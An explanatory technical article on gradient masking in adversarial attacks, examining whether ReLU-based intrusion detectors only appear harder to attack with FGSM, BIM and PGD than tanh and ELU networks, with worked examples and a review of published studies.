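# Gradient masking and activation functions: why ReLU networks can look harder to attack than tanh and ELU networks

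## What do gradient-based attacks compute, and what is gradient masking?

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the measured properties of a network connection, and assigns it to a class. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Most methods for finding adversarial examples compute the gradient, which describes how the model's error would change if each number in the input moved a little, and then move the numbers in the direction that increases the error. In some models, this gradient is useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a model look robust in a test when it is not.

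Each unit of a network applies a small nonlinear function, its activation function, to the weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient depends on the derivative of that function, so the choice of activation function might well affect how well a gradient-based attack works. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of network intrusion detectors, programs that label traffic as benign or malicious. They found that the attacks worked less well on detectors built from ReLU units than on those built from tanh or ELU units. They attribute this to ReLU's zero derivative for negative inputs, call the effect gradient masking, and count it as a defence. Most of the literature uses the same term for an effect that makes a model look more robust than it is. This raises the question of whether the ReLU detectors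 were harder to fool or only harder to attack with a gradient.

### The perturbation budget

Let f be a classifier, x an input and y its correct class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for x as an input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget, and for which f(x′) differs from y. The usual measure of distance is the max-norm, ‖x′ − x‖∞, which is the largest change to any single feature. Under this norm, an attacker may change every feature at once, each by up to ε.

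Attacks can succeed with small budgets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an image classifier's prediction with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, their attack with a budget of 0.25 gave a simple softmax classifier a 99.9% error rate.

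The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the features. elShehaby and Matrawy rescaled their numerical features to unit variance, so their largest budget, 0.5, lets the attacker move each of those features by up to half a standard deviation. For images, an ε of 0.5 can instead mean half of a pixel's brightness range, so results from the two settings cannot be compared by matching their ε values.

All the attacks below are white-box attacks: the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients.

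### One step: FGSM

Training a network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss L, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one number per input feature.

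Near x the loss is roughly linear: a change δ raises it by about δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + …, where the g's are the components of the gradient. If no δ may exceed ε in size, the best choice is +ε wherever g is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A classifier with two features illustrates the attack. Let the score be s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, let a positive score mean "malicious", and let the probability of "malicious" be 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The input x = (0.5, 0.4) is malicious and scores 0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly, with probability 0.574 and loss 0.554. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −(1 − 0.574) times the weights (2, −1), or (−0.851, 0.426), so its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.2, the attack produces x′ = (0.3, 0.6), whose score is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.3 =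 −0.3. The classifier now labels the input "benign", and the loss has risen to 0.854.

The score fell by 0.6, which is ε (0.2) times the sum of the absolute weights (3). No other change within the budget lowers the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one. The smallest budget that reaches the boundary satisfies 3ε = 0.3, so ε = 0.1.

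Multiplying the weights and the bias by 100 changes no score's sign, so every input keeps its label and the boundary is still 0.1 away. But the score at x is now 30, which makes the classifier very confident, and the gradient, computed with enough precision, is about (−1.9 × 10⁻¹¹, 9.4 × 10⁻¹²). FGSM still succeeds despite the tiny gradient, because it uses only the signs and so takes the same step as before.

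If the multiplier is 1,000 instead, the score is 300. The gradient then contains a factor of about 10⁻¹³⁰, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold (about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵), so the computer stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves x unchanged and the tester records a failure, even though all three classifiers make the same decision on every input.

Such exact zeros occur in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers that read marks on voting ballots, found that one undefended network had a gradient of exactly zero at the first attack step for all 1,000 test images. The cause was rounding in the final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities.

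The attack applies the sign function to each feature's derivative separately, so it leaves features with zero derivative unchanged and still moves the rest by the full ε.

### Many steps: BIM and PGD

On a linear model one step is all an attacker needs. A network's loss bends, and the gradient at x may be a poor guide to what happens a distance ε away. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated FGSM with a small step size α, recomputing the gradient each time. This is the basic iterative method, or BIM:

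x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y)) )

Clip keeps each feature within ε of its original value (and, for images, within the legal range of pixel values). They changed each pixel by one grey level out of 255 per step, and for ε = 8 took ten steps, enough to change a pixel by the full ε. They also warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. Write B for the set of all inputs within ε of x. The attack begins at a random point of B and repeats

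xₙ₊₁ = Proj_B( xₙ + α · gₙ )

where Proj_B returns the nearest point of B and gₙ is the direction of steepest ascent. For the max-norm, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, spell out, the projection is plain clipping and the steepest direction is again the sign of the gradient. What separates PGD from BIM is then the random start, along with the option of restarting from many random points and keeping the best result.

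The random start matters when the gradient at x is exactly zero. BIM then stays at x, however many iterations it runs. PGD starts elsewhere in B, where the gradient may be nonzero, but it also gets stuck if the gradient is zero throughout B.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around sample images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist that gradients do not lead to. The conjecture compares gradient-based attacks only with one another, so it does not show that PGD is reliable against a model whose gradients are uninformative.

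elShehaby and Matrawy used FGSM, BIM and PGD, and no others. All three take the sign of the same gradient, so whatever spoils that gradient can spoil all three together. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than three attacks would suggest.

### Where the activation function enters

Take a network with one hidden layer. Unit j receives a pre-activation zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, applies the activation function φ, and contributes to the score with weight vⱼ:

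s(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ φ(zⱼ) + c

By the chain rule the gradient of the score is

∇ₓs = Σⱼ vⱼ φ′(zⱼ) wⱼ

Each unit adds its weight vector wⱼ to the gradient, scaled by the derivative φ′(zⱼ). In a deeper network, these scaling factors multiply from layer to layer. FGSM uses only the sign of each component of the final sum, but shrinking some units' terms and not others' can flip that sign.

Five activation functions come up in this debate. In the table, σ(z) is the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and ELU's scale parameter has its usual value of 1.

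| Function | φ(z) | φ′(z) | φ′(−5) | φ′(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0; 1 for z > 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 1 − tanh²(z) | 0.00018 | 0.00018 |
| ELU | z for z > 0; eᶻ − 1 for z ≤ 0 | 1 for z > 0; eᶻ for z ≤ 0 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | σ(z) | 0.0067 | 0.9933 |
| SiLU | z · σ(z) | σ(z)(1 + z(1 − σ(z))) | −0.027 | 1.027 |

A ReLU unit with a negative pre-activation is inactive, meaning its output and derivative are both exactly zero. ReLU has a kink at z = 0, where its derivative is undefined, so software assigns a value there, usually zero. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. SiLU, also called Swish, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs before flattening out toward zero, so its derivative is negative for some inputs.

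A unit saturates when its output barely changes with its input, so that its derivative is close to zero. Tanh saturates on both sides because its output stays between −1 and 1. ELU saturates only for negative inputs, where it levels off at −1. For positive inputs it is the identity, so it is unbounded above and has the same derivative as ReLU. elShehaby and Matrawy group tanh and ELU together as "smooth, saturating functions" that an attacker can trace easily because their derivatives never reach zero. That is true of the derivatives in exact arithmetic, but a saturated tanh unit still passes back almost no gradient, and tanh and ELU behave very differently for positive inputs.

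ELU is smooth in a weaker sense than softplus, SiLU and tanh. Its first derivative is continuous, but its second derivative, unlike theirs, jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) nonetheless lists ELU among the twice-differentiable activations.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued earlier that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. They named ReLU among the components that engineers had designed to behave linearly because that makes training easier, and added that people tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in their unsaturated, nearly linear range for the same reason. In contrast, elShehaby and Matrawy credit ReLU's piecewise linear structure with robustness. The two claims are compatible if the structure hampers the attack without removing the vulnerability.

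### True and apparent robustness

For a correctly classified input, the quantity of interest is the distance to the nearest adversarial example:

ρ(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖∞ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y

In the two-feature example, ρ(x) is 0.1. The model is truly robust at x for budget ε if ρ(x) is greater than ε. The definition does not involve an attack or a gradient. The true robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which ρ(x) exceeds ε.

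For a real network, ρ(x) is usually intractable to compute exactly, as Carlini and colleagues note, so testers run attacks instead. A successful attack finds an adversarial example, which proves that the network is not robust at that input. A failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found none, so one may still exist. The robust accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its results as upper bounds for this reason.

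An attack's upper bound on robust accuracy can be uninformative. *Busting the Paper Ballot* tested budgets up to 255/255, at which the attacker can set every pixel to any value. The attacker could then replace any image with one of the other class, so the true robust accuracy is zero. Yet a network trained on filled and empty bubbles kept a robust accuracy of 100% under an attack using the cross-entropy loss. The same attack with a loss computed from the scores before the softmax reduced it to 0%.

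Running more attacks tightens the lower bound on a model's worst-case error, if the tester combines the results properly. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues for counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it, instead of reporting the average error rate of the single best attack. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the test set, the better attack's error rate is 50%, but the combined error rate is 100%. The combined rate is still only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

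An attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within the budget. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of inputs to a ReLU network and on 60% of inputs to a tanh network. The true shares could be 90% and 65%. We can use success rates to compare activation functions only if we have reason to think the attack searches both networks about equally well, and gradient masking in one of them would remove that reason.

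### Gradient masking

The term "gradient masking" comes from research on attackers who cannot see inside a model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used it for defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. The output stays constant until a different training example becomes the closest, so an attacker has no slope to follow. Adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier still often fool the original.

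The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) explains the term "gradient masking". During training, some defences push the model's derivatives towards zero near the training points. An attacker who starts at one of those points has no useful gradient to follow, but the model still makes mistakes on inputs slightly further away. The attacker can train a substitute model on the defended model's outputs, use the substitute's gradients to create adversarial examples, and then use those examples against the defended model. This often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

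*Practical Black-Box Attacks* reports a case in which an attacker with a network's real weights did worse than one with a substitute, a copy of the network. The network had been trained on adversarial examples of size 0.15. An attack of size 0.3 using the network's own gradient succeeded on 10.12% of inputs, while adversarial examples from the substitute succeeded on 38.54%.

By this definition, a network is masked only if its gradient fails to guide the attack and adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and colleagues make the second condition explicit when they write that masking can defeat an attack without shrinking the set of adversarial perturbations. This condition separates masked networks from truly robust ones, which also make attacks fail. elShehaby and Matrawy use the term for the first condition alone. Under the full definition, masking can explain ReLU's lower attack success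 rate only to the extent that the lower rate is an artefact of the test rather than real robustness.

A gradient can be large and still be useless to an attacker. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, counts gradients that point the wrong way or are too noisy to follow as gradient masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found, for example, misleading gradients in an image classifier trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. Its average gradient was larger than the ordinary model's, 0.17 against 0.10. But training had weakened the single-step attack by making the loss surface bend sharply right next to the data points, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the surface further away. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations,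 which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, dropped from 0.13 to 0.02.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the subject its standard classification. They reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from how someone designed a defence, as opposed to masking that a network picks up in training, and they sort it into three kinds:

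- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or are incorrect. Non-differentiable operations cause them, and so does numerical instability. The category also takes in models built entirely from differentiable operations where following the gradient does not lead to a high loss overall.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at test time, in the network or in a random transformation of the input. A gradient computed from one random draw is a poor estimate of the average one.
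- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very deep computation, for instance when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over. The product of many derivatives ends up too small or too large to use.

Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on one of these effects, and their attacks completely bypassed six of those seven and partly bypassed the other.

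Masking can also arise in networks that have no deliberate defence. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found it in networks trained with added noise to protect the privacy of the training data. With some noise settings, PGD's success rate on one of their two architectures stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, which earlier work had interpreted as a gain in robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes metrics for its extent. Both points are relevant to ReLU, because the question is whether this ordinary component hides some of the gradient from an attack, and how much.

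It is unclear which kind of gradient masking ReLU would fall under. elShehaby and Matrawy write that inactive units "shatter" the gradient on its way back to the input. A true case of shattering is the staircase function that Goodfellow used in his critique of CLEVER, a method for estimating robustness. The staircase rounds each input up to the next of, say, 255 levels, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere even though its output changes in jumps. A ReLU network has no jumps, and its gradient exists and is correct away from the kinks. An inactive unit's output stays constant under a small enough change to the input, so the zero gradient is misleading only if the perturbation budget is large enough to switch the unit on.

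## Do ReLU networks resist standard attacks better than tanh and ELU networks?

In the intrusion-detection study, ReLU networks resist standard attacks much better than tanh and ELU networks. Several image studies find the opposite, or find that the ranking depends on the attack. Nearly all of these comparisons use the same few gradient-based attacks.

### The intrusion-detection study

elShehaby and Matrawy trained their detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of benign and malicious traffic from a simulated company network. The malicious part includes password guessing and denial-of-service attacks. Each record describes one flow of traffic, which they turned into 123 features. They ranked the features by how well each one separates the classes, and trained networks on the top 12, 30, 50, 75 or 100, or on all of them. The networks had one to five hidden layers, used ReLU, tanh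 or ELU, and either did or did not use dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Training every combination once would give 5 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 180 networks. The figure of about 2,200 configurations would then come mostly from counting the same networks again under different attacks and budgets (three attacks and four budgets would give 2,160).

Before any attack, the detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.995 out of 1 with 30 or more features, and between 0.960 and 0.978 with 12 features. The F1 score combines the share of malicious flows caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

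The implementations of FGSM, BIM and PGD came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. The paper does not report step counts, step sizes or numbers of restarts, so readers cannot judge how thorough the two iterative attacks, BIM and PGD, were.

ReLU networks had the lowest average attack success rate at every depth. Tanh and ELU networks had much higher rates, even with a single hidden layer. The success rate rose with depth for all three activations, but most slowly for ReLU. Dropout made little difference. More features generally helped the attacker, although at some budgets the 12-feature networks were easier to fool than the 30-feature ones.

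These are averages over budgets and feature counts, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals reflect how much the results vary between configurations, but not whether the attacks searched all three kinds of network equally well.

elShehaby and Matrawy's success rate also counts any change from a correct label to a wrong one, in either direction, whereas the threat they describe is a malicious flow that passes as benign. Their accuracy, precision and recall figures together imply that only about 6% of the test flows were malicious. If they attacked the whole test set, most of the attack's successes could be false alarms, and the rate could be low even if the detector missed most malicious traffic. A similar problem appeared in their earlier paper, *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025), where they ran FGSM against five detectors trained on the same source of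 traffic. At ε = 0.1 the deepest detector missed every malicious flow, yet its accuracy was still 80% because it still labelled the benign flows correctly.

### The comparison with adversarially trained networks

The "no-defense defense" in the title of elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 paper is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 30 features, trained in the ordinary way. They compared it with adversarially trained networks that had four and five hidden layers and used all 123 features. At ε = 0.5, the attacks succeeded on fewer than 30% of inputs to the small network. The success rate was above 50% and 60% for the deep ReLU networks and approached 100% for the deep tanh and ELU networks.

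The gap between 30% and 100% is between networks that differ in activation, depth, number of features and training method. Only the comparison among the deep networks isolates the activation. There, ReLU's advantage is roughly 60% against nearly 100%, which is still large. The rest of the gap comes from the other three factors in unknown proportions.

Depth could account for much of it. In the 2025 experiments, the detector still caught 70% of malicious flows at ε = 0.1 with one hidden layer, but none with five. This drop is not purely an effect of depth, since the five-layer network also had some wider layers. Its layers had 64, 128, 512, 128 and 64 units, while the one-layer network had 64 hidden units. If the 2026 networks had the same layout, the small detector had about 2,000 parameters and the deepest one about 156,000.

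The study includes one-layer, 30-feature networks with tanh and ELU, which would be the natural comparison, but the paper reports their results only in averages. It also does not give the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. A network trained on much smaller perturbations could well fail at ε = 0.5, whatever its activation function.

### Clues about masking in the study's own results

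Besides gradient masking, elShehaby and Matrawy give a second explanation, which is that inactive units make the network sparse and so leave the attacker less to manipulate. This is closer to a claim of real robustness, since an inactive unit's output stays at zero when the input changes by a small enough amount.

No experiment in the paper tests either explanation. The supporting evidence is a plot of the derivatives of the three activation functions. elShehaby and Matrawy did not count inactive units, measure how often the input gradient was zero, or run an attack that works without gradients.

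The masking claim also conflicts with the paper's justification for using gradient-based attacks. The introduction describes them as "a theoretical worst-case adversary" that computes the optimal path across the decision boundary. If ReLU hides that path from the attack, the attack is not a worst case for ReLU networks, and its success rate does not measure their robustness.

Some of the results count against complete masking. If every gradient were exactly zero, FGSM and BIM would fail at any budget, but attack success rose with ε at every depth. BIM and PGD also generally beat FGSM, as they should if each freshly computed gradient is informative. These trends combine all three activations, so they don't rule out masking on some inputs to some ReLU networks. Attack success also rose with depth when ReLU networks are considered separately. This counts against masking, because if inactive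 units block the gradient, one might expect more layers of them to block more of it. But the rise was slower for ReLU than for tanh and ELU.

The paper defines the confidence drop as the fall in the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The median drop was large for the one-layer networks, even though their predicted labels mostly stayed the same. This held even for FGSM, which cannot cause a drop where the gradient is zero. So the attacks moved many inputs in a harmful direction without pushing them across the decision boundary.

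But the paper splits these figures by depth, attack and feature count, not by activation, so they are suggestive at best. If the attacks caused no drop in the one-layer ReLU networks, and each activation supplied a third of the data, the overall median drop would be the lower quartile of the tanh and ELU drops, which could still be large.

The deepest networks combined a high attack success rate with a tight cluster of very small drops, which elShehaby and Matrawy read as confident mistakes. But the correct class of a misclassified input has a probability of at most one half, and a network that goes from confidently right to confidently wrong should show a drop in that probability close to 1. The results make more sense if the plotted quantity was the network's confidence in whichever label it chose. The clue holds either way, since neither quantity can change when the input stays the same.

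### Reasons to expect the opposite order

The view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are too linear predicts that ReLU networks should be easy to attack. As in the two-feature example, an attacker can shift a weighted sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which equals

ε · m · n

where n is the number of features and m is the average absolute weight. In a model with many features, tiny changes can therefore add up to a large one. For example, with ε = 0.5 and m = 0.1, an attacker can shift a sum over 30 features by 1.5 and a sum over 123 features by 6.15. (This is one reason to be careful with the comparison above, in which the deep detectors had four times as many features as the small one.)

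The same arithmetic applies to a network wherever it behaves linearly, and ReLU networks are linear over whole regions of inputs, so FGSM ought to work especially well on them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a maxout network, which is also piecewise linear because each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the network's error rate was 89.4%. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point, had an error rate of 55.4% under FGSM, and its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb".

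This supports a contrast between nearly linear and strongly nonlinear models, but it is much weaker as a prediction about ReLU and tanh, because tanh and ELU networks can be nearly linear too. Goodfellow and colleagues did not compare the three activation functions. The radial basis function network may also have had a lower error rate partly because FGSM, which relies on the model being roughly linear, is a poor attack on it.

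In *Using Non-Linear Activation Functions to increase robustness of AI models* (2022), Dror, Birman and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in an MNIST classifier with sigmoid, tanh, ELU, SELU (a rescaled ELU) or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). Attacks on the ReLU model succeeded every time. With the other activations, the success rate was about 10% lower on average.

Their two attacks were FGSM and HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack that uses only the label the model outputs. Zero derivatives do not hinder HopSkipJump, so it is a useful addition that the intrusion-detection study lacks. However, the 10% figure averages over both attacks and all five replacements, so it does not separate tanh and ELU from the rest. It also does not show whether the improvement came from FGSM alone, in which case saturated units could be masking the gradient. The gain is also small, since the attacks still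 succeeded about nine times in ten.

### Activation functions found by search

Two further papers report much larger gains over ReLU. *SARAF* (Salimi, Loni and colleagues, 2023) searched automatically for activation functions that keep a network accurate under attack. The search could give each layer a different function and build new ones by scaling or combining seven standard functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and SELU. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, these functions improved the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image network, by up to 16.9 percentage points under BIM, 18.3 under FGSM and 15.6 under PGD. The group's second paper, *Learning Activation Functions for Adversarial Attack Resilience in CNNs* (Salimi, Loni and Sirjani), used an improved search and raised these maximum gains to 17.1, 22.8 and 16.6 points.

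Both papers used only FGSM, BIM and PGD, which is a more serious weakness than usual because the search scored each candidate by its accuracy under attack. A function can score well by making the network robust or by ruining the attack's gradient, and the score does not distinguish between the two. The search could therefore produce gradient masking without anyone intending it. The reported gains may be real, but checking them would require attacks not used in the search.

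Salimi and colleagues also noticed that ReLU blocks the flow of gradients, but they treated this as a cause of vulnerability, whereas elShehaby and Matrawy treat it as a cause of robustness. Salimi and colleagues measured the gradients during training on adversarial examples and found them weak in the ReLU network. elShehaby and Matrawy cite the second search paper as earlier work on activation functions but do not mention that it found ReLU to be the weak choice.

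### How the order changes with the attack and the training

Standard activations often differ only slightly in robustness on images. *dynActivation* (2026) proposes a function whose shape adjusts during training and compares it with several ordinary ones. Under FGSM at ε = 0.08 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 lost 62.8 points of accuracy with ReLU, 64.0 with Swish and 63.7 with Mish, a smooth function similar to Swish. Under PGD at ε = 0.04, ReLU's lead over Mish shrank to a quarter of a point. These leads are so small that a second training run might reverse the order. This comparison again used only fixed gradient attacks.

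Training choices can matter far more. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven activations in adversarially trained networks, using only FGSM as the attack. With a constant learning rate, ReLU kept 68.0% accuracy under attack and CELU, a close relative of ELU, kept 42.0%. With the same activations and attack but a learning rate that decayed during training, ReLU fell to 50.7% and CELU rose to 57.6%. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* used the stronger AutoAttack suite and found that ReLU beat ELU by 51.4% to 43.1%, but those networks were also adversarially trained, which complicates the comparison.

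The most informative comparison of ordinary networks is in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained three copies of Inception v3, an image classifier, two with ReLU units and one with ELU units. All three were about equally accurate on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers attacked each network using its own gradients, changing each pixel by at most 16 grey levels out of 255. The error rates on 1,000 images were as follows.

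| Attack | ReLU, first copy | ReLU, second copy | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 66% | 70% |
| BIM | 78% | 79% | 74% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The ReLU networks look more robust than the ELU network under FGSM but less robust under BIM. The gaps are only four or five points and there was just one ELU network, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. The third attack takes the same number of small steps as BIM, but moves towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability instead of away from the correct one. It fooled all three networks on almost every image, so their true robust accuracy at this budget was close to zero. The differences under the first two attacks therefore came from how well those attacks worked, not from differences in true robustness at this budget.

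Kurakin and colleagues also compared ReLU with tanh, after adversarial training on single-step examples. Under the least-likely-class attack, the tanh network was more accurate than the ReLU network at a budget of 2 grey levels (35.8% versus 30.2%) but less accurate at 4 (6.6% versus 8.0%).

The same attack would add little against an intrusion detector with only two labels. The least likely class is then the other class, and moving towards it follows the same gradient signs as BIM, except where rounding has made BIM's gradient zero. Testing whether the ReLU detectors' advantage would also disappear requires a different kind of attack, which elShehaby and Matrawy did not run.

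## When does ReLU's zero derivative mislead an attack?

ReLU's derivative is zero when a unit is inactive, and elShehaby and Matrawy say this masks the gradient. The zero misleads an attack only if a perturbation within the budget can activate the unit. Otherwise the zero is correct, because no perturbation within the budget can change the unit's output.

### The switching condition

For the network with one hidden layer, ReLU reduces the general formula for the input gradient, Σⱼ vⱼ φ′(zⱼ) wⱼ, to a sum over the active units alone:

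∇ₓs = Σ vⱼwⱼ  (over all j with zⱼ > 0)

The zero derivative of an inactive ReLU unit is exact. The unit outputs zero at x and at every input close enough to x to keep its pre-activation negative, so deleting it would not change any score there. The inputs that share the same set of active units form a linear region, where the score is an exact linear function of the input and the gradient is constant.

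The gradient can mislead once the attack leaves the region. Like any weighted sum, unit j's pre-activation zⱼ can rise by at most ε times the sum of the unit's absolute weights. An inactive unit can therefore switch on within the budget only if

|zⱼ| < ε · Σᵢ |wⱼᵢ|

If the inequality fails, the unit outputs zero for every input the attacker may use.

The same inequality determines whether an active unit can switch off. If it can, the gradient overstates how far the attacker can lower the unit's output. If no unit can switch in either direction, the whole budget lies inside one linear region. For a detector with two classes, FGSM then finds the strongest perturbation within the budget, as it does for a linear classifier. A failed attack would therefore prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, unless softmax rounding, a separate problem, has reduced the gradient to zero.

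In deeper layers, the condition can confirm that a zero derivative is right but can't show that it is misleading. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its pre-activation does, so a first-layer unit's output changes by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. Multiplying each of these limits by the absolute value of a second-layer unit's corresponding weight and adding the results gives a limit on how far that unit's pre-activation can move. If the pre-activation is further below zero than this limit, the unit stays off throughout the budget and its zero derivative is right. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because the limit adds up worst cases that may not be possible together.

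*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applies a test of this kind, counting the ReLUs that provably cannot switch within the attack budget, whether they are stuck on or off. These made up a significant fraction of the ReLUs in networks trained to be robust, and adversarial training alone raised their number considerably. The number falls as the budget grows. In one network, the count of ReLUs without such a proof rose sharply once the budget passed 0.102. A zero derivative that is accurate at one budget can therefore mislead an attack with a slightly larger one.

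To estimate roughly how many inactive units an attacker could switch on in the intrusion detectors, suppose that a first-layer unit has random Gaussian weights, no bias, and n independent input features with unit variance. The attacker can then shift the unit's pre-activation by at most about 0.8 · ε · √n standard deviations. With 30 features and ε = 0.5, this is 2.2 standard deviations, enough to switch on about 97% of inactive units if the attacker targets them one at a time. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.44 standard deviations, enough for about 34%. These percentages are only indicative, because real traffic features are correlated and trained weights are not random. But they suggest that at the largest budget in the study, an attacker could switch on almost any inactive first-layer unit.

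Switching a unit on does not always help the attack. If the unit's outgoing weight favours the correct class, activating it helps the defender. A change to the input that activates one unit may also push another further below zero.

A zero gradient can be accurate when a whole network is in the flat region. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) gives the example of a random network whose activation is max(0, t − 1), which is ReLU with its threshold moved up to 1. If the input vector is short enough, every weighted sum is close to zero, far below the threshold, so the gradient is zero and a small change to the input does not change the output.

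### One unit, three activations

For example, a classifier might have one feature x and one unit, whose pre-activation is 10(x − 0.1). It labels the input positive if the unit's output exceeds 0.5 and negative otherwise. At x = 0 the pre-activation is −1. With ε = 0.3 the attacker can raise it by up to 3, so the unit can switch on.

| Activation | Output at x = 0 | Gradient at x = 0 | Output at x = 0.3 | Distance to the boundary |
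|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.150 |
| ELU | −0.63 | 3.7 | 2 | 0.150 |
| tanh | −0.76 | 4.2 | 0.96 | 0.155 |

All three versions label x = 0 negative and x = 0.3 positive, so all three have an adversarial example within the budget. FGSM follows the positive gradient of the ELU and tanh versions to x = 0.3 and succeeds. The ReLU version's gradient is zero, so neither FGSM nor BIM moves x. Because of this gradient masking, a tester would record ReLU as robust and ELU as broken, although the boundary is equally far away in both.

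With a smaller budget of ε = 0.05, the attacker can raise the pre-activation only to −0.5, so the ReLU output stays at zero. The ELU output can still rise from −0.63 to −0.39, and the tanh output from −0.76 to −0.46. Neither rise changes the label here, but in a larger network, small rises in many units could add up and change it. Inactive units would then give ReLU a real advantage, whereas at ε = 0.3 they only made it look harder to attack. elShehaby and Matrawy's two explanations, masked gradients and a sparse network that gives the attacker less to exploit, are therefore about the same inactive units at different budgets.

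PGD's random start mostly solves the problem when there is one feature, but not when there are many. With one feature, a third of the interval from −0.3 to 0.3 lies above 0.1, where the unit is active and the gradient is 10, so ten random starts would all miss that region only about 2% of the time. If we replace the single feature with 100 features, each with weight 0.1, and keep the pre-activation at −1, the attacker can still raise it by 3 by moving all the features up together. But the random changes in a random start mostly cancel and typically shift the pre-activation by only about 0.17, so fewer than one start in ten million would switch the unit on.

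In a network with several units, other units supply some gradient, and the attack usually moves. It may still move the wrong way. Let the label depend on the sign of

s(x) = −φ(x + 1) + φ(10(x − 0.1))

and start from x = 0 with ε = 0.3. With ReLU the first unit is active and the second is not, so s = −1 and the gradient is −1. An attacker who wants to make s positive moves left to x = −0.3 and gets only as far as −0.7. Moving right to x = 0.3 would have given s = 0.7. The gradient was nonzero and locally correct, but it pointed away from the only adversarial examples. With ELU the gradient at x = 0 is about 2.7, and with tanh about 3.8, so both point to the right, where both versions of s do become positive.

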